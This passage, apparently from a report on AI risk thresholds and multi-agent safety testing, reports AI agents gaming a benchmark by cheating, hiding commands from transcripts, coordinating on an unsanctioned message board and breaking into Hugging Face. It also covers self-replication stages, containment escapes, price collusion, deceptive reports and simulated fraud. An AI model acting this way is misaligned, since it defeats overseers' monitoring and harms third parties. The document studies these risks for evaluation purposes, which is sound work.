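For novices, the best direct evidence is the laboratory trial with 153 participants. Four people (5.2%) in the group with mid-2025 models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. So few people finished that even if the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have given a significant result less than a third of the time. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

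The trial therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision to treat much newer models as CB-1. But that decision is a precaution, because nobody has demonstrated that novices using these models can do the laboratory work.

OpenAI bases its biology decisions on written tests with numerical thresholds. For the High level, which concerns help for novices, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Three of the thresholds are based on the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, and the threshold for tacit knowledge is based on the experts' most common answers.

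| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four tests once refusals counted as correct, so OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. It also thinks further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

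The Critical level concerns new threats and experts, much like CB-2. Astra scored below the mark on all four current tests, which involve predictions about proteins and viruses. On one, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. But OpenAI calls the marks preliminary, and it set those for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also tested Astra, found gains on longer tasks. A version of Astra trained not to refuse could reproduce biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their original performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

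### Self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI had already passed the red line for self-replication. They had built agents on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, neither of which was among the strongest models of its time. When told to copy itself, the Llama agent produced a live, separate copy in 50% of trials, and the Qwen agent did so in 90%.

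AISI has tested a wider set of abilities. It splits self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's files out of the developer's systems, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. Success on these component tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. When AISI reported these figures, it still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

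A model can score well on each stage and still be unlikely to complete all four. If it had a 60% chance at each stage, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. At 5% per stage, it would do so once in 160,000 attempts. These figures are not forecasts, because the tests simplify each stage. For example, a real cloud company may check who its customer is.

Fudan and AISI disagreed less about what models could do than about where the line was.

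| Wording of the line | Where it puts the models |
|---|---|
| Can start a working copy, given its own files and a computer | Over the line in Fudan's tests |
| Can obtain files and computers, copy itself and keep the copy running | Probably below the line when AISI reported |
| Copies itself without human approval | Unknown, because Fudan's researchers told the agents to do it |

Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to copy itself without both human approval and human help. Fudan's agents had no help, but they arguably had approval, since they were following an instruction. If the red line is meant to prevent copies that people cannot control, starting a copy on request is weak evidence that a system has crossed it. Anyone with access to a model's files can start a copy with a few commands.

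The narrow wording is more useful for open models than for closed ones. An agent built on a model that anyone can download doesn't need to steal its own files, which may be the hardest stage for a closed model. The Fudan result therefore covers more of the remaining steps to the red line for open models.

AISI's judgement may also be out of date. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 pieces of software similar to the first layer of containment around its internal systems. Astra broke through 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI has further layers behind these, and a model that got past all of them would still have to find somewhere to run. But an estimate made before results like these probably overstates how hard it is for a model to escape.

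### Automated AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's line for AI research if AI at least doubles the pace of progress and the faster pace is sustained. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not meet this test and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution. The rise is still striking, given that Anthropic had just concluded that it was below the red line.

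But the index measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster research goes, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace this way. However, the 26% leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. If that help also halved the time for the remaining 74%, research would go 2.7 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to run would reduce either speedup.

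METR's October estimate for Anthropic is a more direct measure. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. AI alone would then bring the pace to 1 + (0.8 × 1), or 1.8 times the old one. Applying the same 80% share to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.6, which includes Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Anthropic may still have been right in July, since METR's estimate may be too high and a few fast months do not amount to a sustained acceleration. But under the standard OpenAI used for Astra's cyber abilities in August, Anthropic would have to say that it could not rule out a crossing.

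At OpenAI, Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging tasks drawn from the company's own experiments, some of which had taken researchers days. OpenAI says this result is below its threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement.

### Rules and judgement

Stated rules determined some of the companies' decisions more than others. The table omits self-replication because Fudan and AISI were reporting research findings, not deciding how to treat a model.

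| Decision | Outcome | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High for cyber | Treated as High | Rule: passed all three tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyber | Critical | Expert judgement of exploits and test results |
| GPT-6 Astra, High for biology | Treated as High | Numerical marks, weighed by judgement |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical for biology | Not Critical | Below preliminary marks on all four tests |
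| Claude Opus 5, CB-2 | Not crossed | Expert judgement |
| Claude Opus 5, AI research | Not crossed | Judgement about a numerical line |

The February cyber decision came closest to following a rule, although OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group also reviewed such results alongside other evidence. Missing one threshold was enough to rule out High in cyber, but OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology even though it missed the threshold on published protocols. That may be sensible if a model can help a novice without passing the protocol test, but then a low score on that test should not reassure anyone about another model.

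Rules based on test scores also become less useful as models improve. By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three kinds of test behind the February decision, the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, because models had become too good at them. The Critical decision then depended mainly on what experts had watched Astra do. Those experts probably learned more from the browser attack than they could have from any score. But outsiders cannot repeat the attack, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and methods to protect systems that may still be vulnerable.

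Anthropic's decisions are also hard for outsiders to check. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Zvi agreed with the safety level it chose but thought its process was "breaking down" and not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. More tests would help only if Anthropic also explained how the results would affect its decisions. For CB-2, it could state in advance how much a model would have to speed up an expert team to cross the red line.

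## Hazards that appear only between agents

OpenAI and Anthropic made each of these decisions about one model at a time. Even if every decision was right, agents built on those models could still be dangerous together. To get from safe models to a safe group, a developer needs two premises:

1. No model crosses the red line when evaluators test it alone.
2. A group of agents does nothing dangerous that none of its members would do alone.

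More thorough tests of single models can support the first premise but provide no evidence for the second. Interaction can change what agents can do, as with the two models that could each perform steps the other couldn't. It can also change what they tend to do, since an agent that would never start an attack might join one others have started.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same point about agents inside a single organisation: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In their example, one agent handles new employees and another sets up computer accounts. If the first agent records a temporary worker as a manager, the second can follow its own rules and still give that worker access to confidential files.

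Hammond and colleagues (2025) produced an early taxonomy of such risks. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) consider that taxonomy the closest work to their own study, which focuses on harm to large parts of society. They call a system's behaviour emergent if it arises from interaction between its components and nobody could deduce it from what each component does separately.

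A test of one model can include copies of it, as when OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents to attack real software. This is a good way to find out what a customer could do with a team of identical agents. But it covers only the teams that evaluators think to assemble, and it leaves out agents from other companies and agents that the developer means to keep apart.

### Rare faults in large groups

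Some of the danger in a large group does follow from its members, because it comes from numbers alone. Suppose a model has a fault that shows up in 0.1% of sessions, such as deleting files that it should have copied. An evaluator who runs 300 sessions has a 74% chance of never seeing it. A company then runs 1,000 agents built on the model, for one session each. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows the fault is

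1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 10,000 agents, the chance is more than 99.99%. This calculation needs only the fault rate and the number of agents, but a threshold for a single model leaves it out because it doesn't state how many copies will run.

The solo fault rate is no longer enough once an affected agent can pass the fault on, perhaps by writing bad instructions into a file that other agents read. On average, each affected agent passes the fault to *R* others, where

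*R* = number of contacts × chance of passing the fault on to each

As in an epidemic, the fault dies out if *R* is below 1 and can spread if *R* is above 1. Suppose each affected agent contacts five others, chosen at random.

| | Chance of passing it on: 0.1 | Chance of passing it on: 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of wide spread from one affected agent | Almost none | About 45% |
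| Agents affected in a group of 1,000 | About 2 on average | About 370 if it spreads widely |

The model's solo score is the same in both columns. The chance that one agent passes a fault to another depends on how agents exchange messages, how readily they act on what they receive, and whether anything checks the messages before they arrive. A test of one agent includes none of these factors. A company could move from the first column to the second just by letting agents read each other's notes without a person's approval.

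Errors can also spread because agents defer to a majority. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a false news story that had far more likes and views than its correction. Seven agents searched quickly and gave weight to popular sources, three checked specialist sources, and another summarised the evidence. After five rounds of discussion, the summarising agent called the false story true in six of ten runs. The three careful agents had done their work well, but the summarising agent apparently gave too little weight to their findings.

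### Copies that fail together

The 63% figure assumes that agents fail independently. But copies of one model may share a weakness, so that the same input makes all of them fail. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies that receive the same input would have a 0.1% chance of all failing, instead of a 63% chance that at least one fails. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. However, a bank can usually cope with the failure of one agent, while 1,000 simultaneous failures might shut down its payments.

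Shared weaknesses also make agents poor at checking each other. Suppose three agents review some code, and each misses 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw only 0.1% of the time. If the agents are copies with identical blind spots, all three will miss it 10% of the time. Even if only half of each agent's misses come from a shared blind spot, the figure is about 5%, which is 50 times the rate for independent mistakes. Reid and colleagues call correlated failures like these "monoculture collapse".

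Agents that work correctly can still cause a problem if they all do the same thing. The scenarios that Darius and colleagues develop include herding among agents that trade electricity. If 10,000 household batteries of 5 kilowatts each start charging when the price falls below the same level, demand jumps by 50 megawatts at once, although each battery has done what its owner wanted. Such scenarios show how a failure could happen, but not how often it would.

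### Competition and collusion

The evidence on competing agents is more direct. Huang and colleagues simulated 15 kinds of group failure, varying conditions such as the incentives and communication between agents. In one simulation, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 each to make. In each of ten rounds, they posted prices and could exchange short messages, and the cheapest seller made the sale. Competition should push the price down close to 10. But if all three charge 15 and split the profit, each earns 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67 a round and 16.7 in total. A seller that undercuts the others at 14 earns 4 once, and very little afterwards if the others cut their prices in response.

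No prompt mentioned coordination. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high.

| Instructions | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

If the persona made no difference, a split as uneven as three runs to none would still occur about one time in six. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that collusion can arise without instructions than evidence of what causes it. A test of one seller could not have found the collusion, because no seller can keep the price up alone.

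Competition can also lead some agents to shut others out. In another simulation, three agents each needed a shared processor for a six-hour stage and later a four-hour stage. The price rose after the first 20 hours, and the agents could not afford any more time. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue, but could first move another agent to the front. In four of six trials, the first agent in the queue moved the third ahead of the second. When promotion was free, the third agent tended to promote the first in return. Together they used all 20 affordable hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4), and the second agent finished neither stage.

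The rules made some failure unavoidable, so this was less bad than it sounds. Without promotions, the three first stages would have taken 18 cheap hours, leaving only two, too few for any agent's second stage. The alliance harmed the excluded agent, but it allowed two jobs to be finished instead of none. When a promotion cost $80, the alliance was only temporary, so a small change in the rules changed how the group behaved even though the agents' roles and goals stayed the same.

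In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents had to claim all three steps of a project between them. Two of the steps paid a fifth as much as the third for the same amount of time. The agents were told that the project would fail if any step was unclaimed after five rounds, but they put off claiming the badly paid steps. The project failed in all three runs, and no agent gained. Huang and colleagues also found that telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough when they could still gain by exploiting the rules.

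In another simulation, two drones explored a map, but only the first could see what each location was worth, and it had to report the values to the second. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false. Most of the false reports were off by one point, enough to steer the second drone away from the best locations. An evaluator could find this fault by testing one model with a scripted partner. Price-fixing is harder to test that way, because it depends on how real competitors respond.

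### Fraud by a team

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides the clearest measurement of what teamwork adds. The researchers simulated a social network with 10 malicious agents and 100 ordinary ones. They instructed the malicious agents to defraud the others, using posts based on 28 kinds of scam. These agents could post publicly, send private messages, ask each other for help and choose whether to cooperate. The researchers tried different models for the malicious agents but always used Qwen 2.5 32B for the ordinary ones.

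| Model playing the fraudsters | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, cooperation allowed | 41% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1, cooperation disabled | 17% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cooperation allowed | 17% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation allowed | 5% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, cooperation allowed | 4% | 0% |

For DeepSeek-R1, cooperation between agents multiplied the number of victims by 2.4 but the success rate per conversation by only 1.7, so it probably also drew more potential victims into conversation. Accomplices posed as relatives or authorities to make a post more credible, suggested tactics to the lead agent and started their own private chats with victims.

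The victims were AI models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. They shared one network, where a single persuasive post could reach many of them, so they are not 100 independent observations. The gap between 17% and 41% is therefore less certain than it would be for people approached separately.

A larger network did not make the fraudsters more effective, but it did increase the number of victims. In a test using DeepSeek-V3 with 100 fraudsters and 1,000 ordinary agents, 165 of the ordinary agents (16.5%) lost money, compared with 18 of 100 (18%) in a network a tenth of the size.

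More capable models were generally more successful at fraud. The weaker ones, such as the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, started private conversations but never obtained a payment from them. Results differed widely among the more capable models. DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on standard benchmarks, but it defrauded far more agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part when the harmful intent was obvious.

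The researchers decided not to set a threshold for collusion, so it has no zone in their results. They explain that the risk comes from a combination of elements, including people and society, which a model's capability alone cannot represent. This seems right, since a payment service that held transfers to strangers for a day might stop many of these frauds without any change to the model. But without a threshold, collusion also has no warning line, and a developer that reads only the zones could easily overlook it.

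### The message board in the Hugging Face attack

Unlike the fraudsters in Shanghai, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no instructions to cause harm and no channel for cooperating. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

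*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them began to look for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents set up a message board, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

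Agents rarely set up boards, since the investigators mention only a few boards among tens of thousands of agents. If ten agents in 20,000 had set one up, the rate would be 0.05%, and an evaluator who tested 300 agents individually would have an 86% chance of seeing none do it. Once it existed, the main board gave every agent that found it far more contacts than the five in the earlier example.

The agents soon divided the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took on its assignments often delegated parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with shared equipment, though they sometimes came into conflict anyway.

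Some of the group's experiments would have been useless to a lone agent. For example, an agent could set up a program to send information about the scoring system to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Other agents volunteered to take down the software they were supposed to exploit, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If this did not work, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its own task, but the other agents would learn from the attempt. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks.

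Useful techniques spread quickly among agents. A few agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. After they posted the method, about 7% of the agents in the investigators' dataset used it, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

The agents also spread a mistaken belief through the board. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, and newcomers picked up this expectation from the board. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the generated flags would have worked. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board still went into getting around the check that the agents expected.

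The attack grew out of this effort, because agents hoped Hugging Face would have clues about the scorer. One agent found working credentials on 10 July and, early the next morning, a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Once another agent had reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped their other work. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping their peers as a reason to take part.

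The incident is stronger evidence about propensity than about capability. Wijk and colleagues think that an agent of similar ability working alone, even for a long time, probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. But they don't list the break-in among those milestones, and individual agents made the key discoveries behind it. They also say that, without more experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were or how much of the coordination helped. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated.

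A solo test could not have measured how readily agents join an attack for the sake of their peers. The 90% figure should not be applied to agents in general, because the board mostly attracted agents that were already trying to cheat, and they were mostly copies of one model. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that an unreleased internal model drove the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the malicious activity. More agents might have refused in a more varied group.

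The counts are approximate because the investigators had to use an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search about 1,300 very long transcripts, more than anyone could have read in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change.

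### Groups that correct their members

Interaction can also make a group safer than its members. In the earlier example, a fault could spread because *R* was 1.25. If agents check what they receive and catch half the faults, *R* falls to 0.625 and the fault dies out.

Voting can also help. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so voting makes the group worse than one agent. If the five agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change their accuracy.

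Huang and colleagues saw groups of agents both correct and adopt a member's error. In a simulated clinic, five agents worked on a treatment plan in sequence. The second agent followed medical guidelines and chose the right plan. The third played a biased senior doctor and recommended a wrong one, and the last two checked and finalised the plan. The final plan was right in all ten runs of one version. It was wrong in all ten runs of another, where the instructions for the last two agents emphasised the doctor's experience but also warned that authorities can be wrong. With only ten runs, the true error rate without the emphasis could be as high as 26%, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between the two versions.

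Deference to a majority can also either help or harm a group's decisions. In another simulation, ten agents debated how to fix a faulty phone, and a moderator made the decision. The moderator gave up a wrong initial view in three of four runs when seven of the ten agents supported the right solution, and gave up a right initial view in all four runs when seven supported the wrong one. These are small samples, but letting agents overrule a moderator who is mistaken may also let them overrule one who is correct.

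Evidence from a real network is more reassuring. For version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues monitored agents running on a program called OpenClaw as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they might pick up unsafe habits from other agents' posts. They concluded that the interaction "may not lead to degradation of safety performance". This tentative result is evidence against the idea that contact with other agents generally makes an agent less safe. It is weaker evidence about collusion and division of labour, because an agent could behave as safely as before on its own tasks and still contribute one harmless-looking part to a harmful project.

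## Testing a group of agents as one system

If an agent can contribute a harmless-looking part to a harmful project, evaluators have to examine the whole project. In a system-level evaluation, they run a group of agents together, set up as they would be in actual use, and judge what the group does.

They first have to describe that configuration. In their 2025 guidance for organisations that run their own agents, Reid and colleagues explain what a simulation of a group has to include:

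- the environment that the agents act on
- every agent, with its model, role, instructions, tools and memory
- the infrastructure the agents share, such as message channels and databases
- the controls on them, such as permissions and monitoring

The description should also include the number of agents. Small details can matter, because rewording an instruction or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to see whether the group behaves the same way. If it doesn't, a good result may no longer hold after the next routine update.

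Evaluators need to include every message channel that agents could reach or create. These channels are especially easy to get wrong. For example, a test built from the configuration OpenAI intended would have left out the message board that the company's agents used in the Hugging Face attack.

Group tests also have to last longer. An agent's next action depends on the messages it has already received, so it may act differently in round 50 than in round 1. More than two days passed between the first message board and the attack on Hugging Face, so a test of a few hours would have ended before the attack.

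The test result should cover the group's whole trajectory, the record of every message, action and change along the way, because a group can do something harmful to reach a harmless final answer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLeak, a test in which groups of agents handle private data. Auditors who checked only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations, since agents also leaked data in their messages to each other.

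### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, each exposing more of the real world to the group's mistakes. In one of their examples, a manufacturer's agents forecast demand, buy materials, plan production and arrange shipping. The forecasting agent misreads a figure in a report, and the others act on its inflated forecast.

The first stage is a simulation of a simplified environment. Evaluators can write the same figure as "105K", "105,000" and "105.000,00" to find out which formats the forecasting agent misreads. They can then cut a message channel, add agents or replace one with a faulty agent. Changing one thing at a time lets them learn what causes a failure. They have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. However, the simulation's simplified tools and short runs may leave out whatever would cause trouble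 in the real factory.

The next stage is a sandbox, where the complete system works with realistic documents and tools but cannot affect anything outside. To measure how much damage an error does, evaluators insert the single misread figure and add up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and shipping. To test whether people would catch it, they give the resulting plans to a human manager and time how long it takes to trace the problem back to the forecast. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends also inserting other faults at this stage, such as missing agents, late replies and contradictory tool results, and recording whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

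In a pilot, the agents handle some real orders under extra supervision. Real orders are better evidence than simulated ones, but the supervision can hide problems. If a manager corrects ten bad forecasts, the group will look reliable even though all ten would have spread through the group without the manager. Evaluators should therefore count each correction as a failure of the group.

The last stage is full deployment with monitoring, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. If two stages give different results, evaluators should find out why before they continue. For example, a failure rate of 1% in the sandbox and 6% in the pilot would suggest that something was missing from the sandbox.

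Until they have real data, evaluators can adjust for the gap between simulation and deployment with a safety factor. They estimate the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the group's failure rate in simulation by this factor, which is larger for less realistic simulations. For example, a 2% failure rate and a factor of 5 give 10%. If the group never fails in simulation, this estimate is zero whatever the factor, so it is better to multiply the upper confidence limit on the failure rate. For 50 runs without a failure, the 95% limit is 5.8%, and a factor of 3 raises it to about 17%.

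Even this works only if the simulation contains the hazard. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer to stress the group rather than repeat ordinary runs many times.

A company can follow these stages only if it controls all the agents. If its purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents, for example, it usually can't inspect those agents or copy them into a sandbox. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible substitutes, which could include copies of the company's own agent. But copies may behave like the original, so the test could miss misunderstandings that arise between different designs. They prefer a shared test environment where every participating organisation runs its real agents. Researchers are still working out how to build one.

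### What TrinityGuard measures

In *TrinityGuard*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) from Shanghai AI Laboratory try to standardise such tests with software that attacks a group of agents and scores the group's resistance to 20 risks in three tiers. They ran it on 300 groups that another program had generated for seven kinds of work, including coding, research and logistics.

| Tier | Risks | Example | What each test covers | Average pass rate |
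|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8 | Malicious text overrides an agent's instructions | One agent | 6.8% |
| Communication | 6 | An impostor poses as a trusted agent | One channel between two agents | 13.2% |
| System | 6 | One agent's failure spreads through the group | A whole trajectory | 1.3% |

To score the system tier, TrinityGuard records a trajectory *τ* = (*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T). Each state *s* contains the agents' messages, tool use and observable internal states at one step. A language model then judges whether any state breaks the rule for a particular risk. The score is

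system score = trajectories with no violation ÷ trajectories sampled

The groups built for research and database work scored 0.0% on this tier, and the best, those for logistics, scored 3.5%.

These results are alarming, but the agents failed 93% of the tests they took alone, so the results don't show that interaction makes safe agents dangerous. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers would have to pick agents that pass the single-agent tests and then measure how often groups of them fail.

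The scoring rule may also exaggerate the failures. A trajectory fails if the judge objects to any one of its states, so a single mistaken objection can fail a harmless one. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless states, and its mistakes were independent, a harmless trajectory of 50 states would fail about 39% of the time. Wang and colleagues leave the judge's accuracy to future work. They also report that groups scored "much higher" on spreading failures and shared false beliefs than on other system risks. But if the six risks count equally, an average pass rate of 1.3% means that none of them can have a rate above about 8%.

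Wang and colleagues also tested four existing example systems, which together passed only 3 of 152 system-level cases. Two of those passes came from one research system, which stopped a spreading failure in two of its eight cases. They credit the system's layers of oversight. But the result could be chance, because two passes placed at random among the 32 cases of this kind would both belong to the same system about 23% of the time.

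TrinityGuard can help a developer find weaknesses to fix. It is less useful for judging how close a group of agents is to a red line, because a test that nearly every group fails cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe group from a very dangerous one.

### Nine benchmarks out of forty

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and found that nine mainly concern multi-agent risk. No other category had more. The nine cover dangers such as collusion, leaks of private data and one agent manipulating others.

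All nine benchmarks use isolated environments and give agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a group of agents that refused to do anything could get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests how failures spread, or how coordination develops over long periods, in groups that are in use. None of the nine combines realistic conditions with broad freedom to act, which OpenAI's agents had in practice once they found a way out.

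Some of the nine show why the choice of scoring method matters. Colosseum, which tests whether agents secretly form coalitions, found that a language model reading the transcripts could not reliably detect collusion, so it compared the group's results with the best the group could have achieved. This comparison can reveal collusion even when the agents' messages look innocent, because colluding agents leave the rest of the group worse off.

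### How far a group is from a hazard

A pass rate measures how often a group of agents fails under attack, but evaluators also need to know how much would have to change before a hazard appeared. The table lists four candidate measures of this. The general ideas come from the literature, but the exact versions and all the example figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

| Measure | Formula or procedure | What the literature supplies | What is illustrative |
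|---|---|---|---|
| Group gain | *G* = *P*(group succeeds) − *P*(best member succeeds) | Comparing a group with a single agent | Giving both the same total compute |
| Spread number | *R* = agents directly affected ÷ faulty agents inserted | Inserting a faulty agent and tracing the damage | Counting agents and comparing *R* with 1 |
| Failure correlation | *φ* = (*p*_AB − *p*_A*p*_B) ÷ √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)*p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) | Comparing agents' answers to the same inputs | Applying this standard statistic to their failures |
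| Critical group size | Smallest *N* at which the hazard rate reaches a chosen limit | Adding agents to look for tipping points | Choosing a limit and counting doublings below it |

**Group gain** measures how much a test of the best single model would miss. On SafeAgents, one of the benchmarks in Li and colleagues' review, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator, a difference of 21.2 points.

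A group of agents and a single model must be compared at equal compute, because a larger token budget can raise a single model's score too. Suppose ten agents share 50 million tokens and complete a simulated attack in 40% of runs. The best member succeeds in 3% of runs with its own share of 5 million tokens, but in 30% with all 50 million. The gain from working as a group is therefore 10 percentage points, and the other 27 points of the group's lead come from its larger budget. Even without communicating, ten agents would produce at least one success about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰), if their attempts were independent and all were as good as the best member.

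If the gain stays near zero across many tasks, evaluators can reasonably test a single model with a large budget instead of the group. A group with no gain can still be over a red line if its best member already is.

The **spread number**, *R*, is the average number of agents that one faulty agent affects directly. To estimate it, evaluators insert one faulty agent per run and count the agents it affects, leaving out those that catch the fault from someone else. A fault can spread widely only if *R* is above 1. If 20 runs produce 18 directly affected agents, *R* is estimated at 0.9, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.4 if the counts vary as independent random events would. The evaluators therefore need more runs to tell whether *R* is below 1. Serious damage is possible even when *R* is low, since one misread forecast may cost millions while affecting at most one other agent.

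**Failure correlation.** The failure correlation *φ* is calculated from *p*_A and *p*_B, the rates at which two agents fail, and *p*_AB, the rate at which both fail on the same case. If two agents that check code each miss 10% of serious flaws, *φ* is 0 when both miss the same 1% of flaws and 1 when they always miss the same ones. A developer who wants no more than 2% of these flaws to get past both agents needs *φ* to be no higher than about 0.11.

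How independent the agents appear depends on the test cases. Reid and colleagues give the example of five fraud-detection agents that might disagree about familiar frauds but all miss a new kind. Testing them only on familiar cases would make them look more independent than they are. Comparing the wording of agents' answers can also overstate their independence, because two agents can express the same mistake in different words.

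Evaluators can estimate the critical group size, where a hazard becomes frequent enough to reach a set limit, by running groups of 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents and recording how often the hazard appears. If the rates are 0%, 1%, 4% and 15%, and the limit is 10%, the critical size is between 40 and 80 agents. A company with 20 agents is then between one and two doublings away from the limit. Agents that can start other agents could reach the critical size without anyone deciding to enlarge the group.

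The answer also depends on how evaluators define the hazard. The Shanghai fraud simulation had 18 victims in the small network and 165 in the large one. The group would have passed a limit of 100 victims in the large network but not in the small one, and it would not have reached a limit of 25% of the population in either.

### A hundred thousand teams

Each of these measures applies to one configuration, and there are far too many configurations to test them all. If a group has five roles and any of ten models can fill each role, there are 100,000 (10⁵) possible assignments. Testing each one 20 times would take two million runs. If each role can also have broad or narrow permissions, the number of configurations rises to 3.2 million. Varying the number of agents, the instructions or the message channels would add more.

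A company that knows which models it will use can test just that combination and repeat the test whenever it changes a model. A model developer has a harder problem because it doesn't know which other models customers will combine with its own.

Random sampling can rule out common hazards. As with the 300 runs in which a model never copied itself, finding no hazard in 300 random assignments would suggest that at most about 1% of assignments are hazardous, provided that each test would have revealed the hazard. But with 100,000 possible assignments, that could still leave 1,000 hazardous ones. Customers also don't choose at random. If thousands of companies use the same cheap combination, one untested assignment could account for much of the real risk, and an attacker would look for the most dangerous one.

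Evaluators can do better by choosing assignments systematically, as software testers do. Many hazards may depend on just two agents, such as one that gives bad instructions and another that obeys them. About 120 well-chosen assignments are enough to try every pair of models in every pair of roles. Doing the same for groups of three takes at least 1,000 assignments, and covering hazards that need a particular model in each of the five roles takes all 100,000.

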